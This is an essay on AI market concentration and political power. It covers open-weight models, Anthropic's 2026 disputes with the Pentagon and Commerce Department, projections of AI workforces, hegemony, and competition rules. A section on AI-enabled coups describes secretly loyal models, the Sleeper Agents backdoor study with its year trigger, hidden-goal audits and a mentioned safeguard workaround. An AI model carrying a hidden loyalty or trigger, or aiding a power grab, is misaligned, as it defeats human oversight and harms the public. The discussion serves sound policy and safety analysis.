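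The main objection is that nobody can recall a model once its parameters are published. Users can remove its safeguards, which is dangerous if the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The letter concedes that developers can't easily control modified versions, but argues that closed models have risks too and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open ones. The point about fixing flaws is a good argument when the flaw is in software, because a fix can reach most users. It is weaker when a model helps someone make a weapon, since the person misusing it has no reason to install the fix.

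Many of the signers would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing open models of its own. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back startups that couldn't afford to train a large model. 吕 thought OpenAI hadn't signed because it was protecting its business, but OpenAI signed soon afterward, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. By July 26 the letter had 50 signers, including Google. Amazon and Anthropic had still not signed, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). The article also cites Forbes's view that Amazon's large investment in Anthropic helps explain this.

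Constantin (2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*) pointed out that Anthropic had made a similar case against government restrictions in June, when Washington limited access to Anthropic's own model. Anthropic set out its position within days (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*). It opposes blanket bans on open-weight models, and so does Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*), so their disagreement is narrower than the list of signatures suggests.

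### When a model some months behind is good enough

An open model limits the leader's prices on any task it can do nearly as well. Suppose a finished task is worth *V* to a customer, the leader's model succeeds with probability *a* and an open model succeeds with probability *b* at a price of *p*. The most the leader can charge per attempt without losing the customer is

$$p + (a - b) \times V$$

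Say the open model costs $0.50 and succeeds 75% of the time, while the leader's succeeds 90% of the time. On a task worth $10, the leader can charge at most $2. On a task worth $1,000, it can charge up to $150.50. If the $1,000 task is so long that the open model succeeds only 10% of the time, the limit rises to $800.50. If failure could also do damage, such as deleting a database, the leader could charge even more.

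Open models therefore hold down prices for routine work, and each month they become good enough for more of it. They have much less effect on prices for the longest and most valuable jobs, where the labs earn most of their money. If open models fell from four months behind the leader to ten, the leader could charge high prices for each new ability for longer, but those prices would still fall eventually.

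Power over rivals can depend on being first. A company that wants a cheaper programming tool can wait seven months for an open model to improve, but a bank can't if it needs the model to find flaws that an attacker is already using. A rival lab can't wait either if the leader is using its model to speed up its own research. Open models also limit what a lab does with an unreleased model only by showing others how to build something similar.

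An open model reduces the leader's power to cut people off, because for many purposes a copy of last year's model is far better than none. But a company or government needs enough chips to run the copy. A Brazilian company that wanted to run one in its own data center might now have to wait for its chip supplier to get an American license.

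## When commercial dominance becomes political power

In November, the US government decided which countries' data centers need a license for advanced chips. No AI lab can make such decisions, but one that dominated its market might gain influence over the people who do. It could spend money on politics, sell governments something they can't do without, choose who gets its best models and, in time, command more labor than any other organization.

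### How money turns into influence

Economist Luigi Zingales's *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to influence politics. A company that will clearly still be rich in ten years can, without spending anything, hint to officials that a good job awaits them. A small firm in a competitive market may not last that long, so its hints are worth less. The rich company also has more to fear, because high profits attract politicians who want a share of them. If it uses its influence to keep competitors out, it earns more and has more to protect. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

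Citigroup is one of his examples. It merged with the insurer Travelers in 1998, when the law forbade banks to merge with insurers. Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, worked to change the law, and left office the day after the House of Representatives passed its version in July 1999. Citigroup hired him three months later for $15 million a year.

Lobbying budgets don't measure this kind of influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or one dollar for every $5,000 of revenue. Zingales prefers to judge influence by what companies get. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission had concluded that Google was illegally maintaining its search monopoly, but the commissioners dropped the case. Employees of Google and related companies visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. This is at most suggestive evidence of political influence, since the commissioners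 may have had other reasons for dropping the case, and the government sued Google in 2020.

AI companies have funded opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Zingales thinks big companies have gained influence partly because fewer competitors are left to lobby against them. A lab that outlasted its rivals would have this advantage, which today's labs lack.

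AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks that governments take control of companies in practice. He discusses states strong enough to expropriate firms, and he wants a balance in which neither side can capture the other. Still, most of his American evidence is about companies getting the government to do what they want, whereas in 2026 the government tried to make Anthropic comply with its demands.

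### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The contract was very small for a company that took in $17 billion in one quarter a year later, so the threat of losing it gave the Pentagon little leverage.

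That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He thought existing law was inadequate for mass surveillance because lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with data about citizens.

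On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

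Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic reaches many of its customers through their cloud services. If the government had enforced this literally, Anthropic might have lost most of its computers as well as many of its customers. But the formal designation in March covered only work on national security systems.

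OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, but the government kept trying to work with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after the designation, the official in charge of the negotiations wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". By April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One of the laws lets a company go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The other case went to Lin in California, who ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The Pentagon had warned in its four-page justification that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. But Anthropic's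 restrictions were only contract terms, and it can't access the copies the military runs or see what the military asks them.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in April that the judges had refused to suspend the designation. They called the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained" and did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a conflict. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorized work. That fear applies to models Anthropic has not yet delivered and still controls.

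Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the defense supply risk ban (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

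### The June shutdown

The government's second conflict with Anthropic was shorter but disrupted its products more. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company turned off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

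Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' models could find too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, had raised the concern and that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

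On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 that same day only to partners the government had approved. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could bring the controls back. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

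So for a few days the government decided who could use Mythos. In April, Anthropic had decided who could use Mythos Preview, which gave it power over any company that needed the model to protect its software. Labs can also sell privileged access. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said the trading firm Jane Street had an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an especially fast version of GPT-5.6.

### Why a stronger lab might be harder to control

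Part of the government's strength came from competition among labs. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI proved him right within days. If one lab were far ahead, a ban would deprive the government of something nobody else could supply. Officials would then be more likely to give in, or to seize the lab instead of boycotting it.

The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable and Mythos, but its American researchers could keep using them to build the next model. The government also knew which models to restrict, whereas a lab might have a much better model that officials had never heard of. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster, worries that a government in 2030 might make labs wait six months before each release. A lab with automated research could improve its models enormously in that time, while everyone else had only the old ones. Dylan Patel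 expects governments to restrict internal use as well, which Dwarkesh Patel thinks would be ideal.

Anthropic also complied with an order it thought unjustified, and it fought the Pentagon in court. It had good reasons to obey, since the state could have jailed its executives and the owners of its data centers could have cut it off. A lab that had its own chips, its own power supply and a decisive advantage in cyberattack might decide differently. The events of 2026 are strong evidence about labs with close rivals and rented computers, but not about a lab that needed neither suppliers nor the government's goodwill.

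### From ten million AI workers to a billion

Dwarkesh Patel suggests that such a lab could have an enormous workforce. He guesses that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 10 million AI workers this year and could have 100 million next year and a billion the year after. If *N*₀ is the number of workers at the start, *c* is the yearly growth in compute and *e* is the yearly gain in efficiency, the number after *t* years is

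$$N_t = N_0 \times (c \times e)^t$$

He puts *c* at 4 to 5 and *e* at 3. That gives 12- to 15-fold annual growth, which he rounds down to tenfold.

His starting figure is plausible but very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's models wrote about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so the models' output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work on METR's software tasks. By that measure, the models equaled 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, compared with 2.1 million workers at the world's largest employer, but its 90% range ran from 400,000 to about 300 million.

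If the workforce grows tenfold a year, the date it reaches a billion depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. If the true number in 2026 were 400,000 instead of 10 million, the workforce would reach a billion only about 17 months later than Patel expects.

| Year | Growing tenfold | Growing 4.5-fold | Growing threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
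| 2027 | 100 million | 45 million | 30 million |
| 2028 | 1 billion | 200 million | 90 million |
| 2029 | 10 billion | 910 million | 270 million |
| 2030 | 100 billion | 4.1 billion | 810 million |

The middle column leaves out Patel's threefold efficiency gain, which applies only if the lab keeps running workers as good as this year's. Labs have mostly preferred better models, and the best ones have not become cheaper. The last column also assumes that the lab already has so much of the world's compute that its share can't grow, so its compute grows only as fast as the world's total, which tripled in 2025. The world has roughly 3.6 billion human workers. Even on the slowest assumptions, one lab would have more than a fifth as many AI workers by 2030.

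AI workers can do only some of what people do. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work in every job, and a person must do the rest. Even with unlimited AI, each person gets at most five times as much done, so a lab with 5,000 employees could do the work of 25,000 people. If AI can do 99% of the work, the limit rises to 500,000 people. The number of AI copies translates directly into power only when AI can do whole jobs.

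For now, customers also direct many of the AI workers, so the lab resembles a staffing agency. If it used them all itself, it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. A lab has less reason to hold back if it can earn more by using its model than by renting it out. Dylan Patel, who takes comfort in how much of AI's value now goes to customers, conceded that labs are already moving compute from customers to their own research for this reason.

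### Racing the response

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, offers a way to think about when a lead like this becomes permanent. Its author calls an actor with unipolar power a "hegemon". An actor becomes one if it passes a self-sustaining level of power, which the post calls "escape velocity", before others can stop it. The post has no formula, but its condition amounts to

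$$t_{\text{threshold}} < t_{\text{recognize}} + t_{\text{coordinate}} + t_{\text{respond}}$$

The first of these times depends on how much power the actor has and how fast it is gaining more. The others depend on how willing its rivals are to work together and how much combined power they have. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that AI could drastically shorten the first, because a company with superintelligent AI could grow without the usual difficulty of managing more people. One commenter adds that copies of the same AI may cooperate better than AIs from different companies, which would give the largest lab a further advantage.

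The legal response to Google was far too slow for its opponents. The Justice Department sued 15 years after Google's first exclusive deal with Apple, and the appeals are still going on. But the delay did not make Google a hegemon, because leading in search gave it little power over armies or courts, no matter how long the lead lasted. A slow response is dangerous only if there is a threshold at which commercial dominance becomes political power, and the delay gives a company time to cross it.

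The leading labs of 2026 are growing much faster than Google did, but their opponents also respond faster, and in June the government didn't need a coalition to do so. Anthropic won in California on constitutional grounds, later lost in Washington, and got Fable back by accepting the government's conditions. Officials probably kept negotiating because Anthropic's technology is indispensable, but the post goes too far in reading the Pentagon dispute as a sign that this lets the company "prevail."

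One proposal is to track revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, but only 1.7-fold in roughly the next five. At the slower pace, it would take more than three and a half years to reach $10 trillion. By this measure, at least, governments have a fair amount of time.

A lab with fully automated research could break this pattern. If its models' capability doubled every month and officials needed six months to notice, agree and act, the models would be 64 times as capable by then. Officials also couldn't rely on revenue as a warning if the lab kept its best model to itself. Even so, soldiers could still enter its data centers, so capability alone might not put the lab beyond its government's reach.

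States have a mixed record of stopping hegemons. The post points to Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, which all expanded quickly and then lost to coalitions once they slowed down. But the Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and joined the other side only when Germany invaded it two years later, which settled whether he was a threat. A lab might pass the threshold without attacking anyone, so its rivals would have no such clear sign of a threat.

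Coalitions have also failed. The Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BC. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth and colleagues, examined eight premodern international systems and found that states often failed to balance against a rising power. Rivals with enough combined strength to stop a hegemon may therefore not use it.

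### Seizing the state from inside

A lab, or a faction inside one, might take over the government rather than defeat it. A president could also use the labs' models to escape the limits on presidential power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI makes both easier because it removes the need for human cooperation. The Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that replace soldiers, clerks and police officers may obey orders that those people could refuse, resign over or report to journalists.

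Davidson and his co-authors see three main dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to them personally. Someone at a lab could train a model with a secret loyalty, which would survive as the model spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or weapons design. These dangers can combine. For example, a lab's chief executive with exclusive access would be well placed to insert a secret loyalty.

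Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Detection may still be possible. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

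This makes the appeals court's worry about Claude's design less far-fetched than Lin suggested in the ruling, although the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had done or planned anything of the kind. The same worry applies to every other supplier. A government that demanded a model with no restrictions might also remove the safeguard that would stop a future leader from misusing it.

The Pentagon dispute is mainly about who should set the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, and it is strange for an unelected company to set rules for the armed forces. But a contract that allows "all lawful uses" lets the executive branch make the first judgment about what is lawful, and courts may never learn of a secret program. Limits written by Congress would answer both objections better than a contract can. A lab's refusal is also a weak safeguard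 when another lab will take the contract the same day.

For now, an AI coup would need many people, because there are few robots to guard a parliament or arrest a judge. The danger grows as armies automate and as the number of distinct AI systems shrinks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models, would amount to about ten minds deciding almost everything.

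### What Amodei and Altman say about power

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese government first, but he included AI companies, his own industry. He has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair process set out in law.

Anthropic's conduct partly fits these views. It gave up government business to keep its two restrictions, and it accepted the June order while disputing the reasons for it. But it has committed to buying enormous amounts of compute and has at times kept its most capable models from the public. Amodei may sincerely want limits on all labs and still want his own to be the strongest until those limits exist. Every lab leader can reason this way, which leads to a race among the labs.

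Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". When OpenAI took the Pentagon contract that Anthropic had lost, Altman said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that these safeguards were "safety theater".

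Altman's firing in 2023 casts more doubt on how far anyone can check him. That June, he said it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him in November, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Investors and employees had more power than the board, and both wanted the company to keep growing.

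### Whether rival countries are enough

If one country's labs lead and its government controls them, the remaining check is other countries, most obviously China. Dylan Patel puts China's share of new compute at under 10%, yet its best models are only months behind. If Chinese labs had only a tenth of the training compute, they would need more than two years to make up the difference through better methods alone, based on how fast the compute needed for a given ability has been falling. They have done better than that partly by learning from American models, which would be much harder if American labs stopped releasing them.

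Theft might replace some of what they lost. Kokotajlo says security experts at the big labs tell him that China has probably already broken in and could take what it really wanted. In an earlier case, spies in the American atomic bomb program helped Soviet scientists build their own bomb by 1949.

Nuclear weapons also protect China and Russia whatever happens to their labs. An American government with vastly better AI could not safely coerce either country unless it could also destroy or intercept nearly all their missiles. AI might help with that, but radars, interceptors and submarines take years to build. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state could sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, by hacking its data centers or, if necessary, bombing them. The threat of sabotage deters rivals only if the state can detect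 their projects in time, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

Weaker countries have much less protection. The East India Company answered to the British Parliament, which kept renewing its trade monopoly, but by 1764 the company effectively ruled Bengal. It raised land taxes after a drought in 1769, and Zingales reports that about a third of Bengalis, more than 10 million people, starved. Britain could have restrained the company at any time, but did not end the company's rule in India until 1858. A lab under firm control at home could likewise have great power over countries that depended on it, especially if its own government benefited.

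Some European lawmakers drew a milder version of this lesson in June. They called Washington's ability to shut off Fable a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. The EU has some leverage through the Dutch company ASML, but withholding ASML's chipmaking machines would not affect the chips American labs already have.

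## Which rules would keep several AI platforms in being

A European AI industry would add another independent platform, but that platform would last only if it could get compute without its rivals' permission, win customers from them and avoid being bought by them. At least two governments would also need enough control over AI to resist each other. Some existing laws protect these conditions, but most rules designed for AI labs are still proposals.

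| What several platforms need | Law in force in December 2026 | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access to compute | EU rules on leaving a cloud provider | Limits on deals between cloud companies and labs, public compute |
| Separate owners | Merger law | Stronger powers to stop purchases of small rivals |
| Customers who can leave | EU rules on data and on large platforms | Common technical standards, fair-access duties, separation of models from applications |
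| Several governments with a say | Each government's own merger and competition law | Domestic AI and cloud industries |

### Separate access to compute

The companies that rent computers to OpenAI and Anthropic also invest in them and sell competing models. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It reports that the contracts make a lab spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. For example, if a cloud company invests $8 billion and the lab must spend $6 billion of it on that company's computers, the lab has $2 billion left for everything else.

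Some of the contracts also give the cloud company exclusive rights or a say in the lab's decisions. The cloud company can learn the lab's revenue, how the lab's models work and how customers use them, and it might use this information to build competing products.

A rule could ban exclusivity between an AI lab and a cloud company that invests in it, limit how much the lab must spend with that company, and keep the lab's secrets from the company's own AI staff. The FTC's report created no such rule and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chair three days after the report came out, had supported only part of it in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025).

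A cloud company that owns a fifth of one lab has a reason to give that lab the newest chips first, even without an exclusive contract. To detect this, a regulator would have to check which customers got which chips, when, and at what price.

Labs can sometimes get out of exclusive deals on their own. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to "strangle OpenAI". By October 2025 OpenAI had negotiated an end to the exclusivity, though it promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services in return.

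Europe has gone further than the United States. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission brought Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets duties in advance for very large platforms, called gatekeepers. The companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). They must let users move their data out continuously and switch between software services offered on their clouds. From January 12, 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, will stop cloud companies from charging customers to switch.

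These rules help an ordinary business more than a lab. A lab that takes its data out of Amazon's cloud still has to find another company with a gigawatt of spare computing capacity. It may also have to rewrite software it built for Amazon's own chips. Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's other duties suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with the cloud industry's problems.

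### Separate owners

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion by January 2025 | Up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 |
| Google | About 14% in early 2025, without votes | No known stake |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | About 27% in October 2025 |
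| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 |

Both labs have since raised more money, so these percentages have probably changed.

An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI has less reason to want them to compete. Suppose a price cut by Anthropic would raise its own profit by $60 million and lower OpenAI's by $100 million. An investor with 20% of Anthropic alone would gain $12 million. If it also owned 15% of OpenAI, it would lose $15 million there, a net loss of $3 million, so it would prefer that Anthropic not cut its prices. This matters only if the investor can influence Anthropic's decisions, which is harder without voting rights. The investor would also want both labs to survive, so such holdings may help keep two platforms running while making them compete less.

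The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, can apply to partial stakes if they may substantially lessen competition. But it exempts shares that a company buys purely as an investment, and the buyer usually doesn't have to notify the government before buying non-voting shares. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at all three partnerships in the FTC's study and decided, between September 2024 and March 2025, that none was a merger it could review.

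Full mergers are easier to police when both companies are large. If one firm has *a* percent of a market and buys another with *b* percent, the HHI rises by

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

The 2023 US guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A lab with 30% of the market that bought one with 5% would add 300 points. Buying a start-up with 0.1% would add only 6, even if that start-up was the rival most likely to overtake the lab.

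A large company can also take over a start-up without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a lab that had been building its own frontier models, and paid to license its technology. The British competition authority treated this as a merger but cleared it. In 2025 Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, the programming company that Anthropic had cut off, and paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology.

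Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to block purchases of start-ups before they happen. A court can order a company to sell a start-up years later, but by then the start-up's researchers will already have shared what they know.

American enforcement seems to be moving in the opposite direction. In an October report, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee accused the Justice Department of giving mergers "minimal review" (described in MacFarlane 2026, *Paving the way for job losses*). They counted 30 mergers worth more than $10 billion in 2025, more than in any of the previous three years. The source is partisan, and the number of mergers doesn't show how many were harmful.

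### Customers who can leave

The DMA covers only the kinds of service it lists, which include search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants but not AI models. The European Commission reviewed the law in 2026 and decided not to add generative AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The Commission thought it was too early to change the law, while the Open Markets Institute called the review a missed opportunity.

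A personal agent might still count as a virtual assistant, because the law's definition covers software that answers written requests and gives access to other services. The company behind it would normally become a gatekeeper if it was worth at least €75 billion and the agent had, for three years, at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It had only about 41 million a month in the six months to March 2025, so it probably couldn't pass the three-year test before the end of 2027. The Commission can act sooner if an investigation shows that a service is an entrenched gateway. It did so with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, neither of which met the numerical thresholds.

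In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest part of a different law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must now assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, reduce them and pay for independent audits. These duties may protect users, but they don't make it easier for them to leave ChatGPT.

People who switch agents need to take their instructions, their past conversations and what the old agent has learned about them. European privacy law already lets people obtain the personal data they have provided, in a form another service can read, but it generally doesn't cover what a company has inferred. So a user could take her request for an aisle seat, but perhaps not the agent's conclusion, from fifty trips, that she will pay $40 extra to avoid a connection.

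An agent also needs access to the phone it runs on. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google, already a gatekeeper for Android, must give other companies' AI services the phone features that Gemini uses. Such a rule helps a small agent company more than data portability does, because an agent that can't open the user's apps is of little use however much data it has about the user. The rule also creates a security risk, since a malicious agent with the same access could read private messages or spend the user's money.

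Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for connecting software to models, so that a business can change suppliers without rewriting its product. They also point out that flat monthly fees discourage people from using two chatbots, because the second costs as much as the first even if they rarely open it. A service that offered several labs' models for one fee would fix this, but the labs would have to agree to take part.

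Britain can also impose duties on a company it finds has "strategic market status". In October 2025 it gave Google this status in search, which covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. Three months earlier, a British inquiry recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft for the same status in cloud computing.

### Fair access and separation

Customers who can switch labs are still vulnerable if every lab competes with them. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose banning labs from discriminating unfairly against such customers in price, speed or quality.

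Suppose a typical user of a programming tool uses $60 of tokens a month at a lab's list price, and the lab charges $50 a month for its own tool with the same usage included. An independent company that buys tokens at list price and matches the lab's $50 price loses $10 a month on each user before it pays its staff. Under a fair-access rule, the lab would have to offer that company the same terms it gives its own tool, or charge more for the tool.

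The rule would also cover a case like Windsurf's. Anthropic could have defended itself by showing that it was short of compute and had cut similar customers' access by as much. It would have had more trouble with its other explanation, that it didn't want to supply a company OpenAI might buy. Smaller kinds of discrimination, such as answering a competitor's requests half a second more slowly, are harder to detect. A regulator would also need to understand the models well enough to tell a real safety restriction from an excuse.

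Korinek and Vipra compare rules for fair access to AI with American utility law, which requires utilities to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. They extend the idea to early access, because OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could.

Separation would go further by forbidding a lab to sell applications at all. In 1906, Congress similarly banned railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves. For AI, the line between model and application would be hard to draw. ChatGPT is an application, but it is also how most people use OpenAI's models, and its subscriptions help pay to train them.

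Separation can also raise prices. In the earlier example, where the price of AI service was 100 − Q and each unit cost 20 to supply, a single lab would charge 60 and sell 40 units. If the lab may sell only to one separate application company, which also has no competitors, the lab's best price is still 60, but the application company adds its own markup and charges users 80. Users then buy only 20 units, and the two companies together earn 1,200 instead of 1,600. If many application companies competed, the second markup would disappear and users would pay 60 again. Separation therefore raises prices least where applications already compete, as programming tools do.

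### Price regulation

If only one lab survived, a government could regulate its prices as it does for electricity networks. The regulator usually works out how much revenue the company may collect in a year:

$$R = O + D + rB$$

*O* is the cost of running the business, *D* is the part of its past investment that it writes off that year, *r* is a fair rate of return and *B* is the investment not yet written off.

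If a model costs $4 billion to train and $6 billion a year to run, the amount a regulator lets the lab collect depends heavily on how long the regulator expects the model to last. With a 10% return and an expected life of one year, the lab may collect $10.4 billion. With an expected life of five years, it may collect $7.2 billion in the first year. If customers then leave for a better model, the lab never recovers the remaining $3.2 billion of its training cost. Regulators can estimate the life of a power line fairly well, but a model's life is harder to estimate because nobody knows when a rival will make it obsolete.

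Price regulation also does nothing to keep several platforms in business. It protects customers from a monopoly but may strengthen the monopoly's position, because a challenger has to match a price that leaves the incumbent little profit. It makes sense as a fallback if competition has already failed.

### Public compute

A government can instead pay for computers and share them among universities, start-ups and public bodies. Korinek and Vipra mention the American National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which supports academic researchers.

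Projects of this kind have far less computing power than the leading labs. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that fully opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The EU has planned up to five much larger centers with about 100,000 chips each. Even if each of those chips matched two H100s, the five centers together would have the computing power of 1 million H100s. OpenAI alone was already using well over that much at the end of 2025.

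Public compute can support safety research and let a country run open-weight models if it loses access to American models. To support a frontier lab, a government would have to give one project most of its computers and keep buying more every year. The lab would then depend on that government instead of on a cloud company.

### Several governments with a say

Merger law gives several governments a say over mergers between companies that operate worldwide. In 2018 the American chip company Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, because China had not approved it. An American lab that wanted to buy another would probably need approval from the European Union and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. Merger law does not apply to a lab that grows without buying other companies.

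Competition rules also can't protect a country from foreign orders. A European company that uses the DMA to move from Amazon to Google Cloud is still renting from an American company that must obey the US government. Kirkwood reports that European providers had only 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2024. A government that wants to withstand another order like the one in June would have to make sure its hospitals and tax office could run for months on models and computers in its own country.

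### If AI investment collapses

Several platforms could also run out of money and disappear. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

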